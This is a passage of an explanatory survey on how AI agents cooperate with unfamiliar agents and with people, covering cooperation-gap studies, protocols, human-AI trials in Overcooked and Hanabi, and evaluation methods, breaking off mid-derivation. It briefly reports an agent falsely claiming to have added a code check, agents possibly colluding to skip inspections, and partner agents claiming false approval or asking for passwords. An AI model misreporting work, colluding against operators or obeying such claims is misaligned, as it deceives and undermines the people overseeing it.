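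In a target population of Grok 3 Mini agents, the agents solve 82% of the mazes together. A newcomer running on GPT-4.1 mini has a cooperation gap of 19 percentage points if its partner starts the dialogue, and 64 if the newcomer starts it. A weak agent may therefore do best to let its partner start.

One likely reason is that models copy each other's style. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, o3 partly adopted its format and planned a few moves at a time instead of mapping the whole maze.

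The last row shows that the stronger model shouldn't always open. A model that does well with copies of itself isn't necessarily the best partner for other models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro writes short messages, which worked well between two copies of it. But with the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it scored only 0.54 to 0.58, depending on which model opened, while the wordier Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 to 0.71 with the same partner.

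### Relay inference

Davidson and colleagues used the effect of the opening message in a method called *relay inference*, in which a stronger model starts the dialogue and a cheaper one takes over. They let o3 write the first message to GPT-4.1 mini and, after the reply, replaced o3 with a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini. That one message greatly improved the results and closed much of the gap. The same happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the weaker model. Since o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, it couldn't have given the others a complete solution. It probably helped by giving them a coordinate system and a procedure to copy.

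Bringing in the stronger model later worked less well. When o3 replaced one of two weak models mid-dialogue, it struggled to recover if the pair had already exchanged more than four messages. By then, the dialogue contained the weak models' errors and way of working.

A company that can afford only a few messages from an expensive model should therefore consider using them at the start, even if it can't control which model the other side uses. Having an engineer write the opening message would be cheaper still. The study didn't test this, but it seems likely to work when the developer knows the task in advance.

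### Does the gap persist?

These models are old as of late 2026, and GPT-5 had already nearly closed the gap on small mazes. Newer models still show the gap on harder tasks.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and could send each other messages. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features. Two GPT-5 agents succeeded in 28% of the tasks, while one GPT-5 agent that wrote both features succeeded in 48%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26% and 47%.

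Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They reduced conflicts between edits but made no significant difference to the success rate. The agents often agreed on who would change which lines but not on what the code should do. In one case, they divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use.

Part of this gap may come from the separate workspaces, since the single agent could see all of its own code. The gap might be smaller for a company that lets agents read each other's work in progress.

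*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tested teams that mix different models. Three agents have to survive, gather materials and fight monsters in the game ALEM, where some tasks require several agents to act together or in quick succession. The researchers compared each of six mixed teams with the average for its members' same-model teams. All six did worse on the tasks that require coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while five did better on the other tasks. The loss is large given that even the best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned only 17.5% of the possible coordination reward in a same-model team. Communication clearly helped here, since that team earned only 5.3% without messages.

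The drop in mixed teams could occur even if the models understood each other. Suppose a task succeeds only if all three agents do their part, and three models do theirs 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. Teams of identical agents then succeed 73%, 22% and 3% of the time, which averages 32%. A team with one of each succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 16% of the time, half as often. Performance also depends on which model does which job. One team of a Gemini and two smaller Gemma models raised its coordination score from 5.0% to 8.6% when the members swapped roles, still below the 11.9% average of their same-model teams.

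Time pressure makes cooperation harder. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. None of five models, each paired with a copy of itself, defused any of ten bombs in real time, while ten pairs of people defused 2.8 on average. Even with a single puzzle per bomb and the clock stopped while the models wrote, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only 39% of the time. However, the people could speak instead of typing, and the researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning to save time.

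The gap persisted in tests published up to June 2026, but its size depends on the task. These tests don't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may do better.

Mixing models can also be an advantage when agents can contribute something useful without knowing exactly what the others will do next. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), agents answered logic questions and then voted or debated. Mixed groups of eight beat the best single-model group by up to 14 percentage points. In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents searched for information and shared their findings through a common hub. Every model in the mixed team did better than it had alone, and the weaker ones gained the most.

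When one agent plans and another carries out the plan, their performance depends heavily on which models are paired. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compared such pairs with same-model teams on a coding benchmark, under the same budget. GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 gained 44 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 lost 36. A developer should therefore test the exact pair it intends to use, with each model in the role it will have.

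### What protocols settle

Companies often connect agents through a protocol, which is a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. For example, a server can list its tools and the inputs each one accepts. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, standardises how agents find out what other agents offer, send them tasks, track those tasks and receive the results.

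These protocols leave agents to interpret most of what a message means. Suppose a purchasing agent orders "500 units by 03/04". The message can arrive safely, in the right format, at an agent that handles orders. But the purchasing agent may mean 500 screws by 3 April, while the supplier's agent prepares 500 boxes for 4 March. The protocol also doesn't determine whether the price is fair, whether the supplier can deliver on time, or what happens if it can't.

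The companies can add an order form that specifies the unit and the date format. Davidson and colleagues object that nobody can write such rules for every situation, or force every company to use them. They also point to earlier attempts to standardise communication between agents, such as KQML, a language from the 1990s. In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh observed that agents from different vendors still couldn't communicate.

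That is a good reason not to rely on protocols alone, but they can still help. One line stating that coordinates give the row first would have prevented the mix-up between the Grok agents. It seems sensible to use fixed formats for anything that comes up in every order and let the agents discuss the rest.

### An opening routine

Agents that meet for the first time can use the beginning of their conversation to find mismatches while they are still cheap to fix. In this invented example, a purchasing agent wants a supplier's agent to deliver custom parts in three batches:

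1. **Agree on terms.** The purchasing agent defines the units, currency, dates and part numbers, and gives an example that would reveal a misunderstanding. "13 April" is a better test of a date format than "4 April", because 04/04 reads the same either way.
2. **State abilities and authority.** The supplier's agent says that the factory can make 200 parts a week. The purchasing agent says that it can approve orders up to £20,000 and that a manager must approve anything larger.
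3. **Confirm the plan.** One agent proposes quantities, dates and responsibilities, and the other repeats them in its own words. They also agree on what to do if a batch is late.
4. **Check progress.** After each batch, the supplier's agent sends the delivery record and inspection results, and both agents confirm that the rest of the plan still holds.

Robots can use a similar routine. In *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a robot that joins an unknown team in the middle of a tidying job. It broadcasts its location, the weight it can lift and its battery life, and its teammates should reply with the same details about themselves. Before each new job, it announces what it plans to do and uses their messages to check whether its choice still makes sense.

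*CooperBench* offers some evidence that confirming the plan early helps. Edits conflicted in 29% of the runs in which an agent shared a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of the others. Agents in successful pairs also named exact files and lines, and both explicitly accepted the division of work. But Khatua and colleagues didn't assign these habits at random, so they can't tell how much of the difference the habits caused.

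The full routine takes too long when time is short. In the bomb game, every word the models wrote used up time. Agents that meet often can save the terms they agreed on and then only confirm that nothing has changed.

### When to trust a partner's claims

In one failed coding task, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so. Its partner relied on the report, but the check was missing from the merged program. The partner couldn't have discovered this in time because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code.

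Agents can also trust too little. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to an agent that had heard its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work wouldn't exist. In another 32%, agents broke their commitments or made ones that couldn't be checked, and the rest came from poor communication. The researchers suggest that training may contribute to this distrust. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, but an agent with its own workspace has to rely on such claims.

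Making the claims easier to check helps with both problems. A coding agent can include the lines it changed and the test results when it reports that it has finished. Even a fairly reliable partner needs some checking. If each of its reports is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, ten reports are all correct only 35% of the time. If a false report leads to 30 minutes of repairs and a check takes one minute, checking saves time on average when more than one report in 30 is false.

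A partner can also be wrong to disagree. In one maze, a Gemini agent wrongly rejected a move that Grok 3 Mini proposed. Grok 3 Mini held its position and went over the map again with the Gemini agent, which then recognised its mistake.

The format of messages can make models too agreeable with other agents. Most interfaces have categories for messages from the system, the user and the model itself, but none for messages from another agent. A partner's message may therefore look like a request from the user, whom developers train the model to help. Davidson and colleagues dealt with this by telling each model that it was talking to another agent and labelling every message from that agent.

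A developer should do at least this much, and restrict what a partner's message can authorise. If the supplier's agent says that the buyer's manager has approved a higher price, the purchasing agent should ask the manager. It shouldn't reveal its maximum price or the company's passwords just because its partner claims to need them for the task.

Agents could also cooperate in ways their operators don't want. For example, if the parts are running late, the two agents could agree to skip the inspections. Operators should therefore record what their agents say to one another and limit what they can do, even when all the agents come from the same developer.

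## Working with people

People differ from unfamiliar software in ways that affect how designers should train and test a system. They make mistakes, get tired and change their approach as they learn. They also have expectations about machines and judge how the work felt. Somebody who finds an agent frustrating may stop using it even if they get a lot done together.

### Mistakes, learning and expectations

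A system can beat the best human players at a game and still cooperate badly with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why. When one side's gain is the other's loss, a human opponent's mistake can only help the agent. In a shared task, a mistake hurts both sides, especially if the agent was counting on the person to choose well. In one of the paper's examples, the agent picks a branch that leads to a payoff of 8 if the person then makes the best choice. The person makes the other choice, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

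People also learn during the task, which lets them compensate for a poor agent. Carroll and colleagues watched people play Overcooked with agents trained by self-play. In one kitchen, these agents always carried soup out by the same route, even when a person stood in the way. People worked this out and kept the route clear. A pair's score therefore partly measures how well the person adapts.

Some participants hardly tried to cook and instead watched the agent or got in its way. They knew they were playing with an AI, and the researchers suspect this made them want to see what would break it. People may well do the same to a delivery robot on a pavement.

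### Training with a model of people

To prepare an agent to work with people, designers can train it with a model built from recordings of people, keep its planner's choices close to what people would do, or train it with simulated partners and no human data.

Carroll and colleagues tried the first approach. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to build a human model by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. They then trained an agent to score as high as possible when playing with this model, and used the other half of the recordings to build a second model for testing.

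In the trial, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than both self-play agents and agents trained in a population of three. In the other two, it did about as well as the better of these. It had learned to use both cooking pots, as people do. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only one pot and would wait for its soup while the person filled the other.

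The researchers excluded 41 games, many because the person wasn't cooperating, which weakens this evidence. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Excluding these games makes sense for a kitchen assistant whose owner wants its help, but not for a robot that has to work among passers-by who may not cooperate.

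A poor human model can also hurt performance. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that relied entirely on the cloned human model. It did much worse than a planner that knew its partner's exact policy, because it often got stuck in a loop with its partner.

### Training without human data, then with a little

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with self-play partners saved at different skill levels and uses no human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* tested it with 114 people. Each played 20 one-minute games with agents from five training methods, and after every second game said which of the last two partners they preferred.

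Fictitious co-play had the highest average score. Its advantage over an agent trained with a human model was half the standard deviation of scores across games, according to a rough calculation from the published test statistics. People preferred it by a smaller margin, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Removing the less skilled training partners made the biggest difference, lowering the score with people by nearly a full standard deviation.

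A later trial was less favorable to training with simulated partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* tested nine agents with 80 people in two kitchens, one of which allowed both onion and tomato soup. In that kitchen, an agent trained with a simple human model did better than every agent trained directly with simulated partners. When there are more ways to do a task, simulated partners are probably more likely to miss the ones people use. The human model in the 2021 trial was also built from less data. Its designers recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build it, while the later study had 20 to 50 recordings.

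The best agent in the 2024 trial combined both sources of data. The researchers:

1. Trained a generative model on many games between simulated partners.
2. Continued training it on the recorded human games.
3. Used it to summarise each human game as a short list of numbers, and averaged these lists.
4. Generated training partners whose numbers were close to the average.

The resulting agent scored 60% higher than the strongest earlier method in one kitchen and 43% higher in the other. A generative model trained only on the human games improved on the simple human model in just one kitchen, so the simulated games still helped.

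If people fall into distinct groups, averaging could produce a summary that describes nobody. This may happen, for example, when half walk clockwise and half anticlockwise. A designer can check for distinct groups by looking at the individual summaries, and generate partners around each group separately.

### Keeping a planner close to human play

An agent that gets the highest possible score with a human model may still act in ways no person would expect, because a small error in the model can make a strange action look profitable. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL that penalises such actions. It chooses the policy π that maximises

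expected payoff of π − λ × KL(π‖τ)

Here τ is a policy that imitates people, and λ sets how closely the planner follows it. The *KL divergence* measures how far the two policies differ:

KL(π‖τ) = Σₐ π(a) × ln(π(a)/τ(a))

It is zero when they are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. If u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

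τ(a) × exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose a cook can carry an onion around the counter, which is worth 1, or pass it across, which is worth 1.5. People carry the onion 90% of the time and pass it 10% of the time. The planner's choice depends on λ:

| λ | How often the planner passes the onion |
|---|---|
| **10** | 10% |
| **1** | 15% |
| **0.2** | 58% |
| **0.1** | 94% |

With a high λ, the planner copies people's habits, including their mistakes. Lowering λ makes it mostly pursue payoff, but it still never takes an action that has zero probability under τ. This restriction makes the planner much less likely to develop private codes like those that agents invent in self-play.

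When several players act at once, the payoff of an action depends on what the others do. piKL assumes the others also balance payoff against human habits, and it repeatedly recalculates every player's policy. In a version of the board game Diplomacy without messages, the resulting policy predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation and played much better.

Meta's agent Cicero applied this idea to full Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate non-binding agreements in private and then move simultaneously. Cicero predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversation, then uses piKL to improve the predictions and choose its own move. A language model writes messages that fit the moves Cicero plans for itself and seeks from the recipient, and filters remove messages that make no sense or would hurt its position. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language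 models with strategic reasoning* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

Cicero's results in Diplomacy show that an agent can win people's cooperation through conversation. They don't show that those people benefited, because Diplomacy players compete for a fixed total, so Cicero's gains came at somebody's expense.

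Hanabi is a better test because all players share the score. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of penalty both to train a Hanabi agent and to plan its moves. The agent scored higher with a varied group of human players than human experts did with the same group. Comparison with experts is probably a harder standard than the cooperation gap, which compares a newcomer with typical members of the population.

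### How much human data is enough

Cicero's developers had about 125,000 recorded games, far more than most developers can collect. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tests what developers can achieve with less. It provides 3,079 Hanabi games between people, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. Developers test their agents with *human proxies*, simulated players that the organisers built from a much larger collection of games. The organisers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train with them.

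In two-player Hanabi, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, did better than the baselines that used the small dataset. A few thousand human games therefore don't guarantee an improvement, even though a few dozen helped in Overcooked. This may be because a Hanabi hint can depend on subtle conventions, while Overcooked players can see each other's routes.

Human proxies are cheap and give repeatable results, but they may be less varied than people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared people in Overcooked with models trained to imitate them. It recorded each player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put in the pot, and found that the models didn't cover the full range of human behaviour. Proxies are useful for choosing which agents to try with people, but an agent that does well with proxies still needs a human trial.

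### When score and preference disagree

People don't always prefer the partner with which they score highest:

| Partners compared | Higher score with people | Preferred or rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent trained with a human model, agent trained in a population (Overcooked, 2021)** | No clear difference | Human-model agent |
| **Rule-based agent, other-play agent (Hanabi, 2021)** | No clear difference | Rule-based agent |
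| **E3T, cross-environment training (Overcooked, 2025)** | E3T | Cross-environment training |
| **State blocking, earlier methods (Overcooked, 2026)** | State blocking | State blocking |

The Hanabi result comes from Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. People preferred SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules, to the other-play agent on nearly every measure, and they generally viewed the other-play agent negatively. Other-play had already scored much better with people than self-play, and scores alone gave no reason to choose between it and SmartBot.

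*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* describes a trial with 80 people, 40 in each of two kitchens. The E3T agent, which had trained in those kitchens, scored highest. The agent trained across many environments had never trained in either kitchen, but people rated it higher on seven measures, including how well it adapted and how enjoyable it was to work with. It also collided with people least often. The researchers suggest that it follows a person's lead even when the person has a poor plan, which lowers the score. A designer has to decide how much of the score to give up for an agent that follows people's lead, and the answer will be different for a kitchen assistant and a rescue robot.

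The two goals don't always conflict. When Kang and colleagues tested state blocking with people, it had the highest score in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery, and the best ratings for how smoothly the pair worked together.

Participants' comments help explain such ratings. In the 2021 trial of fictitious co-play, one person wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In the 2024 trial, one person began leaving onions on the counter to save time and was pleased when the agent started doing the same. People complained about agents that moved onions around for no apparent reason. These comments suggest that people want a partner that acts predictably and responds to their actions.

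All the Overcooked trials used short games, so they show which agents make a good first impression more clearly than which ones people would want to work with for a month. The researchers were also usually testing their own method.

### Language-model agents in real time

An agent built on a language model can discuss a plan with a person, but it may take several seconds to respond. In a shared kitchen, the person will have moved by then. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) pairs the language model with a simple program that handles routine actions immediately. The model works in the background to infer what the person intends and adjust the program's strategy.

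The researchers tested the agent in real-time Overcooked with 71 people aged 18 to 31. They excluded three for missing data or passive play, leaving 36 people in one kitchen and 32 in another. They report that the agent did significantly better than other language-model designs, both with simulated partners and with people.

This design seems sensible for any task where the language model is slower than the person. But the simple program can perform only the actions its designers gave it, so an unexpected request still has to wait for the language model.

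### Designing a trial with people

A developer should recruit participants from the people who will use the system. Online volunteers are convenient, but according to the 2024 study, they may not represent the wider population. Tests with students can't show how a warehouse robot will work with a 55-year-old at the end of a night shift. If tiredness affects how people use the system, the developer should run some sessions with tired participants.

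Participants' experience with the task matters too. In the trial of *CooT*, a network that adapts to recent interaction, only seven of the 36 participants had played Overcooked before. That sample is reasonable for testing a product aimed at beginners but poor for testing a tool that experts will use.

The number of people a study needs depends on whether each person meets one agent or several. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a developer needs about 128 people if each meets only one of two agents. If each meets both, and a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 are enough. But people may carry habits from the first agent to the second. Randomising the order spreads this effect evenly between the agents without removing it, so a developer who wants to study how habits form should have each person meet only one agent.

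Playing more games with the same person doesn't replace recruiting more people, because researchers can learn a lot about one participant from twenty games but little about anyone else.

If people will have time to learn when they use an agent in practice, study sessions should be long enough for them to learn too. *CooT*'s participants played eight consecutive games with each agent, which lets researchers compare the first game with the last. The participants knew the agents only by colour, so method names couldn't influence their rankings.

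Payment also affects how people play. In the trial of fictitious co-play, participants earned $4 plus 10 cents for every dish, and the average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 dishes over 20 games. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) instead gave its 130 student participants a bonus in each kitchen for reaching a set number of points. Paying per dish gives people a reason to keep trying after they pass the score that would have earned a fixed bonus. But either kind of bonus may encourage people to do a bad agent's work for it, which makes the agent look better.

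For this reason, the developer should measure more than the score:

- **Share of the work.** If the person delivers nine soups out of ten, a high score says little about the agent.
- **Collisions or interruptions per completed task.** An agent that stands in a corner all day has few collisions, so the raw number can be misleading.
- **Ratings.** Useful questions ask whether the agent adapted, whether it was predictable and whether it was frustrating.
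- **Willingness to continue.** *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) asked its 25 participants whether they would like to work with the same AI in future.

A few questions and a space for comments will often be enough. In the cross-environment trial, answers to different questions tended to rise and fall together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was about 0.87), so a longer questionnaire may add little.

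Comparing agents with one another shows which is best, but not whether any is good enough. Measuring the cooperation gap also requires scores from people who work with each other under the same conditions. Carroll and colleagues had these scores, and in some cases people did significantly better with the human-model agent than with another person. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, eight people also played with a human expert, whose scores show what is possible but don't measure the gap.

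The developer should decide before the trial which sessions to exclude, then report the results with and without those sessions. In the 2019 trial, the choice of exclusions determined whether the advantage over self-play was statistically significant.

### When to defer, explain or hand over

An agent should usually *defer*, meaning follow the person's way of doing things, when the difference between that and its own way is small. Suppose a robot and a person reach a narrow doorway together. Waiting delays the robot by 3 seconds, and if both go, sorting it out delays the robot by 8. If the person gives way with probability p, the robot's average delay from going first is 8 × (1 − p) seconds, so it should go first only if p is above 62.5%. The person's annoyance, which this calculation leaves out, is another reason to wait.

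Always deferring can be just as unhelpful, because two partners that both wait get nothing done. The human-model agent in the 2019 study took the shorter route when it was carrying a plate to collect soup, even if a person was in the way. When it was carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the route the person chose. If a person's plan could injure someone, an agent should stop and say why rather than defer.

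An agent should explain itself before doing something that will look wrong to a person who lacks its information. For example, a robot taking a longer route because the floor is wet should say so before it sets off. The Overcooked agents trained by reinforcement learning couldn't send messages, so their trials don't show how much explanations help. But short messages about plans doubled cooperation between people and S#, which suggests that explanations are worth testing.

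An agent should *hand over* a task to a person when the expected benefit outweighs the interruption. Suppose the agent gets a task right 80% of the time and a person gets it right 95% of the time, but taking over requires two minutes of the person's time. If a mistake takes 20 minutes to fix, the agent's mistakes take 4 minutes to fix on average, while handing over takes 3 minutes on average (2 for the person to take over and 1 to fix the person's mistakes), so the agent should hand over. If a mistake takes only 10 minutes to fix, the averages are 2 minutes for carrying on and 2.5 for handing over, so the agent should carry on.

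The person also needs time to understand the situation. If this takes 10 seconds and the agent notices a problem 4 seconds before it becomes dangerous, the handover comes too late. The agent should first stop safely, then tell the person what happened, what it has tried and what they need to decide.

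## Testing with unseen partners and stating a guarantee

A system can cooperate well with all its training partners and still fail with the ones it meets in use. Developers therefore have to test it with partners they did not use in building it. The guarantee they can then state depends on how many of these partners there were and where they came from.

### The test procedure

1. Fix the target population and the tasks before looking at any results.
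2. Collect test partners that nobody used for training or tuning, preferably ones that other teams made by other methods.
3. Let the test partners work with one another and record their scores.
4. Put the system in the place of one partner at a time, under the same conditions.
5. Report the score of every pairing as well as the average.

For the second step, *JaxAHT* (2026) provides test partners for a foraging task, Overcooked and Hanabi. Some follow hand-written rules, some are trained with reinforcement learning, and some are based on human data. Some test partners should adapt if the real ones will. Sriraman and colleagues made adaptive partners by writing a set of fixed partners and training best responses to different subsets of them.

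The fifth step matters because an average can hide a failure. In this invented example, three kinds of partner are equally common:

| | Company X | Company Y | Human drivers | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Company X** | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| **Company Y** | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| **Human drivers** | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| **New system** | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

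Human drivers average 0.75 with a randomly chosen local and 0.55 with the new system, so their cooperation gap is 0.20. The gap is −0.02 for company X and zero for company Y, so the mean gap is only 0.06. A developer who saw only that mean, or only the 0.95 that the system scores with copies of itself, would miss that human drivers do worse with the system than with a local.

If the developer then changes the system to do better with these human drivers, the drivers have become training partners, and the next test needs new ones.

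### Swapping one member of a team

Stone and colleagues compare two candidate agents by replacing a random member of a team that reaches a minimum score with each candidate in turn. Both face the same tasks and teammates, so neither benefits from easier tasks or better teammates.

The procedure ranks the candidates but doesn't show whether either is good enough. If they average 0.41 and 0.40 with teams that averaged 0.80 before the swap, the first ranks higher even though both perform poorly. A tester can fix this by also recording each team's score before removing a member and using the average drop after the swap as a cooperation gap for teams. The procedure also has no rule for deciding whether a small difference is due to chance, and it leaves out teams that perform below the minimum, even though a deployed system may have to join such teams.

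### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for larger groups, including groups whose members have conflicting interests. Developers can train their agents in an environment as much as they like. The test then adds a *background population* of agents that the developers have never had access to. The first version had over 80 such scenarios in 21 environments, with 2 to 16 players.

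The motivating example is a car maker that doesn't know whether its vehicles will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The test therefore includes both cases, as the later Concordia contest did with visitors and residents. A third kind of scenario fills every place with copies of one policy. In a task of running chemical reactions, one algorithm's agents did well together but badly when copies of a single agent filled every place, because some of them had specialised and relied on others to do the rest.

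The designers make the background agents by rewarding them for particular events and combining the resulting behaviours with simple rules. One agent cleans a shared river only if others are cleaning it. The designers then run each agent for 10 to 30 games and reject it if it doesn't behave as intended.

The main score counts only what the tested agents earn, so a system can score well by exploiting its partners. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward generally scored lower than selfish ones, but that the background agents earned more on average alongside them. They suggest using the background population's earnings as a secondary measure. Developers whose systems are required to protect partners should make it a main measure.

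Melting Pot tests agents with unseen partners but in environments they already know, an assumption that *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) states explicitly. This was a weakness in a later contest, which had 23 teams and 51 held-out scenarios in the final test. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, according to the organisers, the winner used hard-coded behaviour for specific environments. The paper also estimated how well each entry coped with scenarios that demand cooperative abilities. The top entries were more likely to score highly where no such ability was necessary, and some lower-scoring entries cooperated better. The winner might therefore have been the wrong choice for working with strangers.

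### ZSC-Eval

In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) focus on how to choose test partners. They give each simulated partner the task's normal reward plus random bonuses or penalties for certain events, such as picking up a plate. This produces partners with different habits that still try to complete the task. The team also trains an approximate best response to each partner.

The toolkit then selects partners that call for different responses. It describes each best response by how often various events occur, and measures how similar these descriptions are. The diversity of a set is the determinant of its table of similarities. For two descriptions of length 1, this is

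1 − s²

where s is their similarity. If two partners call for the same response, s is 1 and the diversity is zero, however differently the partners themselves behave. If the responses have nothing in common, s is 0 and the diversity is 1. The selected set also includes earlier, less skilled copies of its partners.

The final score, *best-response proximity*, is the system's score with a partner divided by the best response's score with the same partner. Suppose a system scores 60 with an expert and 30 with a novice, while the best responses to those partners score 80 and 40. The proximity is 0.75 in both cases, so the system is not penalized for scoring lower with the novice.

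ZSC-Eval's rankings came close to those from tests with people. The researchers ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens, first by their scores with people and then with three kinds of simulated partner. The table shows how well the rankings agree, where 1 means identical order:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **ZSC-Eval's partners** | 0.90 | 1.00 |
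| **Models that imitate people** | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| **Self-play agents** | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the methods that ranked first and fourth with people swapped places when tested with self-play agents. The comparison covers only five methods in two kitchens, but it is a good reason not to rely on self-play partners alone for testing.

The toolkit's designers acknowledge that someone has to choose the events by hand, and that these may not fully represent real partners. The test leaves out any partner whose unusual habit matches no event on the list. Proximity also compares the system with an ideal partner instead of with the locals, so it doesn't measure the cooperation gap. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, so a system that matches the best response with 80% of partners and scores zero with the other 20% gets a perfect average of 1. They also recommend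 reporting the range of the middle half, but that range leaves out the same failures.

### How a test can make a system look better than it is

Partners from different random seeds of one algorithm are easy to make but tend to resemble one another. The other-play agents in Hanabi, for example, did well with partners from other runs of the same method but badly with Color Bot. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) found a milder effect, with two methods doing moderately better with unseen partners trained with reinforcement learning than with partners that followed hand-written rules.

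Weak partners can make a system look better than it is in two ways. If the partners do badly with each other, a system that joins them can do just as badly and show no gap between its score and theirs. Measuring how close the system comes to the best response doesn't remove the problem, because current methods also come closer with moderately skilled partners than with experts, as Wang and colleagues found. Testers should report results for experts separately.

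The task may also be too easy. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents for each of the five standard kitchens and paired them with one another. They then trained ten more agents per kitchen, starting each game from situations taken from games between different agents. These new agents still trained only with copies of themselves.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after varied starts |
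|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents trained with ordinary self-play already cooperate with unfamiliar agents from other training runs, so a better method has nothing to improve. In the other three, much of the difference disappears once agents have trained in more situations.

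A variant of the earlier cat-and-dog game shows how this differs from learning a convention. Alice now sees the animal and presses any of several buttons. Whichever she presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob can always identify the animal from the number, so he and Alice don't need to agree on a convention. But if Bob has trained with an Alice who always presses the same button, he has never seen the other bulbs and fails with a new partner who presses a different one.

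Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. That seems right for the first two kitchens but slightly overstated for Coordination Ring, where agents with varied starts still scored 71 points less with strangers than with themselves. The gap also depends on how researchers train the baseline. Kang and colleagues found a 66-point gap for self-play in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues found a 2-point gap, although both sets of agents scored about 255 with themselves. A new method can therefore look much better because it is compared with a version of self-play that does unusually badly with strangers.

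Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which, for example, only one cook can see the recipe. In one of these kitchens, self-play agents scored 154 with themselves and −55 with partners from other training runs. In another, fictitious co-play had the smallest drop of the four methods, from 35 to 6, but only because it did badly even with copies of itself. A small drop from self-play to cross-play is therefore a good result only if the cross-play score is high.

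For language-model agents, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) separates teamwork from ability. Each model first does a task alone with all the facts, then with a scripted teammate that behaves well, and finally with one that creates a problem. The benchmark scores a model only on tasks it can do alone, which makes failures easier to explain. But a weak model may face fewer and easier team tasks than a strong one, so comparing their scores requires knowing how many tasks each solved alone. The benchmark also compares scores on public and secret tasks, which can reveal whether developers have tuned a model to the public ones.

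### What a number of partners supports

Suppose a tester draws n partners independently from the target population and gives each an average score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the average over these partners exceeds the population's true average by t or more with a probability of at most

exp(−2nt²)

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives the margin that the tester must subtract to be 95% confident:

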